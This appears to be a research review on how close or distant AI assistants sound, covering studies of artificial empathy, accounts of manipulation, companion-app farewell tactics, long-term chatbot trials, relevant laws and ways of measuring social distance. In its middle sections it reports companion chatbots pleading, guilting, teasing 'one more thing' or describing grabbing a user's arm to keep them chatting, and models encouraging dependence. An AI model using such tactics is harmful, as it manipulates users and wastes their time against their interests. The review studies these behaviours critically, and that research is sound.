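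Labeling advice as an AI's can make it seem only slightly less empathic, and the effect may not be specific to empathy. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated advice with the human label about a quarter of a standard deviation more empathic than advice with the AI label. They also rated it more reliable by almost exactly the same amount, so they may have been marking down AI advice in general. They rated advice with the joint label no higher than advice with the AI label.

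There is also evidence that people benefit from sympathy they know to be artificial. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones. Telling them the true source removed this difference, and they felt equally heard by both. The same paper cites research in which a 25-minute conversation about feelings helped people whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

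These findings are consistent if good wording raises a message's rating, the AI label lowers it, and the net effect depends on the human message used for comparison. An AI can more easily outscore a hurried message from a stranger than one from a friend who knows the user's manager. The evidence doesn't support the view that artificial sympathy is worthless or that it can replace a friend's.

People may discount sympathy from an AI because they value sympathy partly for the time and emotional effort someone put into it. If so, "I'm heartbroken for you" probably loses more value than "you found out from a group chat" when people are told an AI wrote it, because the first depends on somebody having the feeling. The second shows that the assistant took in what happened, and the draft to the manager is useful whoever wrote it.

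The discount can also affect messages that an assistant writes for the user to send. Workplace Insight reports that people valued a supposedly human reply much less when they suspected that an AI had helped write or edit it. So if a user asks for a condolence letter to a friend, polished sympathy from the assistant could make the letter mean less to the friend. The assistant can ask the user for one memory of the person who died and include it in the user's own words, even if they're clumsy.

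## When familiarity becomes manipulation

A user can dislike an assistant's familiarity without being manipulated by it. If an assistant calls Robert "Bobby" and he hates it, the nickname doesn't change what he believes or decides. But a user may enjoy an assistant's friendly manner so much that they buy the more expensive insurance policy it recommends. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to manipulation, because the users it works on have the least reason to complain.

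### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, in which the manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions without that person noticing.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation by what the manipulator intends. Noggle holds that beliefs ought to fit the evidence and emotions ought to fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, emotions or desires away from what the manipulator thinks they ought to be. By this definition, someone who sincerely gives bad advice is mistaken rather than manipulative.

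On a third view, manipulation bypasses reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a version of this view in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), where an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

These accounts differ on whether small talk before a question about income is manipulative. REA, the animated estate agent, talked about the weather to prepare for asking what the user could afford. The user may not realise what the chat is for, so it counts as hidden influence unless the purpose is obvious, as it may be to anyone who has dealt with estate agents. For Noggle, it depends on whether the resulting trust is justified. The chat only calms an unnecessary worry if the agent needs the figure to avoid showing unaffordable flats, but it makes the user trust someone they shouldn't if the company will use the figure to raise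 the price. On a strict reading of the third view, the small talk is wrong in both cases, because the weather is no reason to reveal a salary.

A companion app that pleads when the user says goodbye is a harder case for the hidden-influence account. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) includes a message in which the app claims that it exists solely for the user, begs them not to leave and says it needs them. The pressure is obvious. Susser and colleagues could answer that the commercial motive is hidden, but many users can guess it. Noggle's account can still classify the plea as manipulation. Guilt is appropriate when you have hurt someone, so a company with no reason to think that closing its app hurts anyone is trying to cause guilt that it considers misplaced. The plea does give the user a reason to stay, though a false one, so it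 bypasses reason only if the emotional pressure stops the user from thinking about it.

Now suppose an assistant gently tells a user that a scan has found a growth and that they need a biopsy. The kindness is open and exploits nothing. A strict reading of the third view would count it as manipulation too, because kindness is not evidence about the growth, but frightened people reason badly and a calm tone may help them think. For Noggle, the kindness becomes manipulative only if it is meant to make the growth seem less serious than it is, perhaps to keep the conversation pleasant.

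Noggle's account gives sensible results in all three cases, but it depends on what the manipulator believes. A model may have learned to plead with users because pleading kept them talking, without anyone having chosen that behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such messages come from training, developers' instructions or something else. Still, a company that measures the effect of the pleading and keeps it has chosen to use it.

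A practical test for hidden influence is whether the assistant could state the purpose of a friendly remark without spoiling its effect. It could say "I'm putting this gently because it's frightening news" and the gentleness would still help. But if it said "I'm asking about your weekend so that you'll tell me your salary," the question would no longer work.

### Is displayed closeness always deceptive?

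Some critics think an assistant's closeness is dishonest whatever its purpose. Kuss and Leenes (2020) argue that human-sounding conversational agents are by definition "designed to deceive", and the campaign group Public Citizen calls such systems "counterfeit humans".

The best argument for this view holds whether or not models have feelings. Between people, warmth is evidence about future behaviour. A friend who says "I'm here for you" gives you reason to expect that they will answer the phone next week, because people who care usually do. An assistant can produce the same sentence without being any more likely to help later. Telling users they are talking to software may not remove the expectation of help, since people can respond to a kind word before they think about where it came from.

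*Who Cares?*, by Branch and Covaci, gives examples of such empty promises. It compares warm and neutral replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to the same messages. In one message, a user who hasn't slept for days and thinks others would be better off without them asks the assistant to stay with them. The warm reply urges the user to get human help but also offers to stay in the conversation, which implies a companionship that ends with the session. In another message, a user asks about a rejected application. If a government chatbot says it is sorry the user is dealing with this, it appears to side with the user against the institution it represents.

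Branch and Covaci don't conclude that the neutral style is always better, since it could seem dismissive to someone in crisis. For that person they suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by clear steps towards human help. For users with dementia they lean towards the neutral style, because such a user may take in the warmth and miss the reminder that no person is there. They wrote the messages themselves and did not test the replies on users, so they can argue about what a tone implies but have no evidence of what people infer from it.

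The best reply to the critics is that conventional warmth deceives nobody. A letter to the tax office may end "Yours sincerely", and a cashier may wish a hundred customers a lovely day, without anyone inferring affection. "I hope the heating is back on soon" doesn't create a false belief either, because everybody recognises it as courtesy. Removing all warmth from an assistant may also give users a false impression of hostility, since a person who responded to four days without heating by asking only for the date would seem cold.

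This reply works for courtesies, but not for everything an assistant might say. No convention makes "I missed you" an empty phrase when the assistant has a record of the user's last visit. The reply also depends on courtesies staying harmless over months of daily use, which only experiments can establish.

### Friendliness and the sense of risk

In *Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective*, 320 people took part in an online-shopping experiment with a chatbot that was either warm or cold and either competent or incompetent. Only warmth lowered the risk that customers perceived, and only competence made them more willing to accept the chatbot. Both made them feel a stronger tie to it.

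Warmth reassured people and competence didn't, which is odd because a chatbot's tone is weak evidence of whether the shop will deliver the goods or protect a card number. Their reassurance looks like a faulty attitude in Noggle's sense. But shoppers may start out more nervous than they need to be, in which case a friendly chatbot brings their fear closer to the actual risk. The experiment varied the chatbot's style but not the risk of the purchase, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

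KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (October 2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct effect on perceived risk. Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, explains that people who feel comfortable with a system rely on that feeling when they judge technology they can't inspect. However, a survey can't rule out the reverse: people who already trust their assistant may enjoy it more and come to think of it as human-like.

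Lower perceived risk matters most when the user is about to give something away. Moon found that people bought more from a computer that had confided in them, which suggests that closeness can affect what people do as well as how they feel. There is little evidence of this kind about current assistants.

### How companion apps respond to goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot when they could close the window. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and manners make it awkward to ignore the chatbot's reply.

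To see how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with an app and then said it was leaving, 200 times for each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure or a lure to prolong the conversation, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

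The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and the person could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

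| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |

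The hint kept people longest, for an average of 98 seconds compared with 16 after the ordinary goodbye, and did not make them significantly more likely to abandon the app. Curiosity explained much of its effect. With the other tactics, people often wrote back because they were angry. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra messages, although guilt might matter more after months with the same companion.

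People also kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. Even among people whose arm Jessie had "grabbed", 44% stayed polite. People who stay polite to Jessie are in much the same position as Goffman's reluctant customer, who buys something to save a street salesman from embarrassment, except that Jessie isn't known to have feelings.

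In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on closeness. Even a formal assistant could use it by saying, "There is one further risk in your contract. Would you like to know what it is?" If the risk is real, the assistant should state it outright. By contrast, the ordinary goodbye in the Jessie experiment was a warm wish for a calm and peaceful day, and most people left soon after it.

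De Freitas (2026), summarising this research for a webinar, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they sense a manipulative intention. This gives some support to the hidden-influence account, at least for the hint, which works better when people don't see its purpose.

These experiments show that a farewell message can change behaviour, but not that it does lasting harm. Participants said goodbye because their paid time was up, not because they had somewhere to be, and even the hint kept them for less than two extra minutes on average. None of them had a prior relationship with Jessie. An app that used the same trick every night could waste far more of a user's time, or the user could learn to ignore the trick.

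### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

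In a month-long study, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk beyond a required minimum, so heavy use may have caused the loneliness or resulted from it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the drop.

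The random assignment gives better evidence, and it doesn't support a simple link between a friendly manner and dependence. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than people assigned text on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and people assigned the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower than the text group.

However, an automatic classifier labelled ChatGPT's messages as empathetic more often in text (47%) than in the engaging voice (43%) or the neutral one (29%). People also talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm the voice does by drawing them into longer conversations.

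People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence, so someone can come to rely on an assistant even if they only discuss subjects like history or technology with it.

There is also evidence that AI companions help users. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that people who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, but companion users were less lonely than that group on most days. A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts.

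### Training a model to seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of manner. It used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers. The team trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers they could add to the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship, or subtract to make it avoid one. This gave them five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly.

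Each of 2,028 UK adults was randomly assigned one version of the AI and had a five-to-ten-minute conversation with it every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional subjects, and others discussed UK policy. The table uses 100-point scales to compare the versions that sought a relationship and the versions that avoided one.

| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
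|---|---|
| Engaging, in the first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, in the twentieth | +4 |
| Helpful | no significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 |

Over the month, people came to like the friendly versions less and the colder ones more. Yet their sadness at the end of conversations grew, more steeply with the friendly versions, and they felt less understood. Their mood was slightly better after talking to a friendly version, but after four weeks the friendly versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

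Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, which also occurs in addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would come to want it more while liking it less. If the conversations were also emotional, it would be one in every 11.

Both appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and the most intense version put people off. By the study's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak. The version that made users most attached was also one of the most pleasant, so a developer can't rely on users to reject a manner that makes them attached.

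The rise in belief in AI consciousness is a problem for the view that warmth deceives nobody. It appeared after a month but not in a separate study in which 1,506 people had a single conversation, so repeated friendliness may gradually change what people think AI is. But the steering vector used to make the models friendly also encouraged simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, which could easily have caused the change on their own. Some of the difference may also have come from the unusually cold comparison models making AI seem less conscious. Most people still thought that AI was not conscious.

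The other effects are open to similar doubts. Humour, personality, self-disclosure and invented experience all varied together, so nobody can say which of them made people sad to leave. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. The topic also increased reliance on the AI more than the model's manner did, by 8.6 points compared with 2.7.

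Even so, the results make it harder for a developer to claim ignorance. If a company knows that a certain manner makes people more eager to return without improving their wellbeing, and keeps it to bring them back, it is cultivating a desire it has no reason to think is good for them. On Noggle's account, that is manipulation, even if everything the assistant writes is pleasant.

### Is it attachment?

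Psychologists use "attachment" to describe a bond like that between a child and a parent, so a user who is sad that a month of conversations is over is not necessarily attached in this sense. An article from Harvard lists four signs of such a bond: people want to stay close to the other, are distressed by separation, turn to the other for comfort, and feel secure enough to explore the world because of the other. In it, De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four, citing among other evidence a study of 14 Replika users.

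Reviews of the research are more cautious. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, from July 2026, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, but only three measured it as a form of attachment. The other five borrowed their approach from addiction research. According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, the available evidence does not establish dependence on a companion AI as a clinical disorder.

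The direction of cause is uncertain too. Problematic use often goes with loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem. But *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that surveys taken at one moment can't show whether the distress or the AI use came first. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reports that people with problematic use tend to see the AI as warmer and more trustworthy, which could be a cause or a result of the habit.

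Closeness is one of several things that keep people using a chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about chatbot addiction and identified three types: escapist roleplays, pseudosocial companions and epistemic rabbit holes. The last can happen with an assistant that never uses the person's name. Making an assistant more distant would remove one possible source of dependence but leave others, such as an endless supply of interesting answers.

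### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, even if the influence isn't hidden. It also applies when distorting someone's behaviour is a system's effect but not its aim, so there is no need to identify a manipulator with beliefs and intentions.

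But the ban applies only if a technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit the Act's description of manipulative techniques. The hint about one more thing may well distort a decision, but an extra minute and a half of chat is hardly significant harm. An app that kept a depressed teenager awake every night would be a much stronger case, and the Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age or disability in harmful ways.

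In 2020, Kuss and Leenes complained that EU privacy law gave some protection against manipulative agents but missed the real problems. The AI Act deals with part of that complaint. Besides the ban, it requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't prevent an AI that has identified itself from claiming to miss the user.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also provide a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. People harmed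 by a violation can sue.

An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that part. The law therefore doesn't stop a companion from pleading with an adult who wants to leave. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but it could arguably cover a general-purpose assistant that remembers its users and chats about their lives. Legislatures across the United States introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

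In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like interactive services that included how a service should respond when a user wants to leave. The final rules were due to take effect in July 2026. The draft barred providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and required them to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Services offering emotional companionship had to give users an easy way to leave and stop promptly when asked, without obstructing them. The draft applied to services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the user, so it would not cover a plain letter-writing assistant, but it might cover one that greeted Sam by saying how much it had missed him.

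## How social distance can be measured

Measuring an assistant's social distance requires measuring three things, which can differ. Displayed distance is a property of the text, so a researcher can estimate it without consulting the user. Perceived distance is how close or remote the assistant seems to the user, and wanted distance is how close or remote the user would like it to be. If an assistant calls Sam "mate", the text displays closeness, but Sam may take the word for a sales technique and feel no closer. Sam may also not have wanted closeness at all, only a corrected email.

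### Scoring a text by who might have said it

People can often guess from a remark alone whether a friend or a stranger made it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, turned that guess into a calculation. A language model can estimate how probable any string of words is, so they compare how probable a text is after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". The calculation has four steps:

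1. Keep only the first 300 characters of the text.
2. Put each of several phrases for a close speaker in front of it, have the model compute the probability of each result, and add the probabilities up.
3. Do the same with the phrase or phrases for a distant speaker.
4. Divide the total for close speakers by the total for distant speakers, and take the logarithm.

As a formula:

T(s) = log (P₊(s) / P₋(s))

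Here s is the text, P₊(s) is the total for close speakers, and P₋(s) is the total for distant ones. Both are averaged over 100 runs to reduce noise. With different phrases, the same formula can measure other qualities. The score for human-like tone is called HumT, and the scores for social perceptions, which also cover gender and status, are called SocioT.

| Score | Phrases that raise it | Phrases that lower it |
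|---|---|---|
| Human-like tone (HumT) | "He said", "She said" | "It said" |
| Social closeness (SocioT) | "My friend said", and the same with partner, girlfriend, boyfriend, husband, wife | "The stranger said" |
| Warmth (SocioT) | "The friend said", and the same with lover, mentor, idol | "The stranger said", and the same with enemy, examiner, dictator |

A simplified example uses one phrase on each side and one sentence from each of the three replies to Sam's email about the heating. The probabilities are invented and are given per billion.

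| Sentence | After "My friend said" | After "The stranger said" | Ratio | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "State the date on which the heating failed." | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| "Four days without heating sounds miserable." | 6 | 3 | 2 | +0.69 |
| "Ugh, Sam, not AGAIN." | 10 | 1 | 10 | +2.30 |

The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical. A sentence scores −1.39 if it is four times as likely to come from the stranger as from the friend, and +1.39 if the reverse is true.

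To check the scores, four annotators each judged 600 texts, half written by language models and half from the web. They decided, for example, whether each text was more likely to come from a human-like entity or not. They agreed well about human-likeness and social distance (a kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well about warmth. Texts they judged close or human-like had significantly higher scores. But the annotators were students who knew the project and worked on related research, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of what closeness sounds like.

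The closeness score does not separate familiarity well from related qualities. In model-written texts, it correlated at 0.87 with human-like tone, so a reply that sounds like a person nearly always counts as sounding like a friend. Five of the six close speakers are partners or spouses, which may bias the score towards romance and away from the ease of a colleague. The warmth score, which *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also uses to check retrained models, contrasts "friend" with "stranger", so it is poorly suited to recognising a warm stranger, such as a pharmacist who hopes a customer's heating is back on soon.

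The measure also has practical limits. Its probabilities come from GPT-2, an old, small model whose estimates of who says what reflect American English, so it would not help in choosing between *du* and *Sie*. It covers only the first three hundred characters, or about fifty words, so it would miss "I'm always here for you" at the end of a page of dry tax advice. As written, the formula's score also depends on how common the opening phrase is and how many phrases are on each side, so zero is not necessarily neutral. Comparing two replies is safer than drawing strong conclusions from a single score.

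### Why politeness and formality scores are poor substitutes

Software for scoring politeness is older and easier to find. For the best-known version, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and from users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five people rated each request on a slider, imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. The average request scored 0, and these features moved the score up or down:

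| Feature | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | +0.87 |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more" | +0.49 |
| "Could you" or "would you" | "Could you" | +0.47 |
| Greeting | "Hey, I just tried to" | +0.43 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |

"Hey" and "could you" raise politeness scores by almost the same amount, although "hey" shows closeness and "could you" keeps a distance. Politeness theory predicts this, since positive and negative politeness both protect face. A single politeness score therefore can't measure social distance, because an assistant could become much more familiar without its score changing.

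The classifier, trained on Wikipedia, correctly told polite from impolite requests there 84% of the time, compared with 87% for people. Its accuracy fell to 68% on Stack Exchange, compared with 81% for people. These tests used only the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests. In the middle half, where much of what an assistant writes probably belongs, all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite in fewer than one case in ten.

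Measures of politeness can also miss cultural rules. In Iran, a taxi driver may tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time", but under the custom of ritual politeness called *taarof*, the passenger should insist on paying. A classifier that doesn't account for *taarof* can rate a reply as polite even if the passenger thanks the driver and leaves without paying. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether language models could follow the custom. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from the model Llama 3 as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what Persian custom called for.

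Formality scores come closer to measuring social distance, because slang and contractions are signs of familiarity. The scores usually run from 0 to 1. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) used a formality classifier to score advice from AI and from online communities. The classifier is about 91% accurate on its benchmarks, but that figure depends heavily on what "formal" means in the data. Much of the data comes from GYAFC, a collection of informal sentences that workers rewrote to be more formal. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018) reports that rewriting raised the average formality score, on a different scale, from −1.06 to only 0.12, so a "formal" sentence was often just less casual than the original.

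*Casual as an Anchor* (2026) shows how much measured formality depends on the definition used. A conventional classifier accepted 91.1% of roughly 100,000 sentences labeled "formal", while GPT-4o, using a stricter definition, accepted only 9.8% of a sample of 1,000. Neither figure is simply right, but reporting that an assistant is "90% formal" tells readers very little. Formal prose can also be intimate. "I shall remain at your side throughout this ordeal" contains no slang, but few people would want such closeness from a program checking their invoice.

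### Using a language model as the judge

A developer can instead describe the behaviour of interest and have a language model look for it. A model judge can use the whole conversation to distinguish an offer of help from an offer of friendship, which a count of contractions can't do. It can also identify which politeness strategy is used instead of combining them all into one score. Identifying the strategy is informative, since *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models rely on negative politeness even where people prefer to build rapport.

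A model judge's reliability depends on what it has to detect. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, a judge matched the researchers' labels for 91% of 43 rewritten remarks, all of which two researchers had already agreed on. It matched human labels for only 70% of 135 pieces of feedback about things like recitals, recognising all 31 bald statements but only one of 14 hints. The people who labelled the feedback knew what the speaker really thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" meant the recital was dreadful, while the judge was given only the words. Context can also help a judge. Gohari Sadr and colleagues told theirs what Persian custom required in each scene, and its verdicts agreed with human ones in 94% of the 50 cases they checked.

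Judges are also cheap enough to use on many models. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models, released from 2023 to 2025, for relationship-seeking behaviour on a ten-point scale. The scores rose by almost a point a year.

### Benchmarks that follow a whole conversation

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), an early benchmark for closeness, tests models with single messages. It has 368 prompts in which a user invites companionship, and it classifies each reply as reinforcing the companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all the models tested. But closeness usually builds up over a conversation, and a single-message test can't show that.

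Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, had one model play a user and talk to another for five turns. They looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming a body. They counted first-person pronouns directly and recorded any other behaviour as present when two out of three model judges found it. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the cases first appeared after the opening turn. Once a model had shown one behaviour, it was also more likely to show others in its next message. The researchers also compared their measurements with people's impressions, which few studies of displayed distance do. They had 1,101 participants talk to either a very human-like system or a minimally human-like one, and the participants' impressions matched the measurements.

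The conversations in that benchmark were friendly and put no pressure on the model. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which a model plays users who try to draw an assistant into a relationship over up to 12 turns. One of these users is Ray, a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree who starts with small talk. In different versions, Ray treats the assistant as human, grows attached to it, comes to depend on it, does all three, or does none of them. Late in the attachment version, he treats the assistant as one of the most important relationships in his life.

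Singh and colleagues collected 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply on seven signals, each from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the relationship), with 1 as neutral. One reply that scored a 3 included the line "Yes, come to me first". When the user pressed in all three ways, xAI's Grok models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash ended with average scores above 1.5, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5.

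The judges agreed almost perfectly about which models were worse, but not about how bad they were:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average when the user applied no pressure | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Highest-scoring model compared with the lowest | 7.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Models that got significantly worse under full pressure | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

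GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0. The scoring instructions allow a 1 for ordinary sympathy towards a distressed user, and Singh and colleagues think that GPT-5.2 applied this allowance to everything. This small difference in interpretation changed the verdict in 10 of 24 planned comparisons and reversed the direction of the effect in seven of those. Developers can therefore rely much more on a finding that model A is more reinforcing than model B than on a finding that it is seven times as reinforcing.

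Even rankings become unreliable within a single model. The judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but the average was only 0.47 among conversations with the same model. A company comparing two slightly different versions of its own assistant is closer to the second situation. The Claude judge gave Claude models the best scores, and the same model also played the user, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the order because GPT-5.2's ranking was nearly identical.

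CoMPASS can detect only when an assistant is too familiar, not when it is too distant. An assistant that answered Ray's grief with "Please state your query" would score a perfect 0 because it maintained every boundary.

### Asking people how close an assistant seems

Perceived distance is in the user's mind, so researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. The best-known is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which psychologists devised for human relationships. It shows seven pairs of circles that overlap more and more, one circle for yourself and one for the other person, and you choose the pair that best describes the relationship. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) adapts it by making the other circle an AI companion. Other scales ask about different aspects of the relationship:

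| Source | What people rate |
|---|---|
| *I am here for you* (2025) | One item, from "not emotionally close" to "emotionally close" |
| Kirk and colleagues | Whether the AI is more like a tool or a friend |
| Kirk and colleagues | Feeling connected and understood, which is close to what people mean by rapport |
| *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) | 18 items on what a machine is like as a partner in dialogue |

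A single question is quick enough to ask after every conversation, but researchers can't check whether the answer is consistent with answers to similar questions. The Partner Modelling Questionnaire takes longer and covers more than closeness. But people's answers stayed fairly stable when they repeated it four and twelve weeks later, so a large change over a month would probably reflect a real change in how they see the assistant.

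A number from any of these scales is hard to interpret alone. If Sam picks the third pair of circles, that doesn't show whether Sam feels too close to the assistant. A good remedy is to have users rate other relationships in the same way. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports a study in which 101 users of the companion app Replika completed the same measures for eight kinds of relationship, including a stranger, an acquaintance and a colleague. Sam's answer would be much easier to interpret alongside Sam's rating of a helpful colleague.

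Perceived closeness also depends on more than tone. Kadambi and colleagues found that people feel closer to a more competent model, so better spreadsheet formulas could raise the score even if the model's manner stayed the same. People can also perceive personalisation that isn't there, which measuring the text would not reveal. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, participants who talked to a model with no memory of them still rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised than the colder ones on a 100-point scale.

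### Finding out how close people want it to be

The simplest way to learn what distance users want is to ask them, before or after they use the assistant. But stated preferences can mislead, as preferences about *du* did in the Swiss health-chatbot study.

Researchers can instead show people two answers to the same question and record which they choose. Developers already collect many such choices for training. Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five collections. In every collection, the preferred answers sounded less human than the rejected ones. They also sounded less warm and more socially distant. The difference was small. It was largest in PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, where the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. Greetings may be an exception, since people leaned towards the more human-like answers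 to them, but that difference could have been due to chance.

However, these choices don't isolate the effect of tone. In one pair, a user asks how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected answer is "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one starts to explain how, which is more useful whatever tone the user likes. In another pair, the rejected answer to "how old are you?" is "i am 30 years old", which is false. Longer texts with longer words also tend to get lower HumT scores, so some of the preference may be for fuller answers.

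A smaller comparison came closer to testing tone. Annotators chose between a model's ordinary answers and those of a version trained with DumT, a method for making a model sound less human. They preferred the less human version for 40% of the questions and the ordinary one for 36%, not a significant difference. Their comments are more useful than the totals. Those who chose the less human answers called them "less wordy" and "more to the point", and some disliked an AI that claimed to be sorry or to care. Others liked the ordinary answers for being friendly and engaging.

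Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *CompanionSim*, also found that closeness can put people off. They generated 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot showed behaviours such as validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions or a body, and calling the user "my darling". More than 4,000 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria then rated the chatbots. On average, these behaviours made the chatbots slightly less likable and less trusted. Claiming a relationship with the user lowered every rating, but so did criticising and dismissing the user. The raters only read the conversations, though, and an endearment that sounds absurd to an onlooker may please the user.

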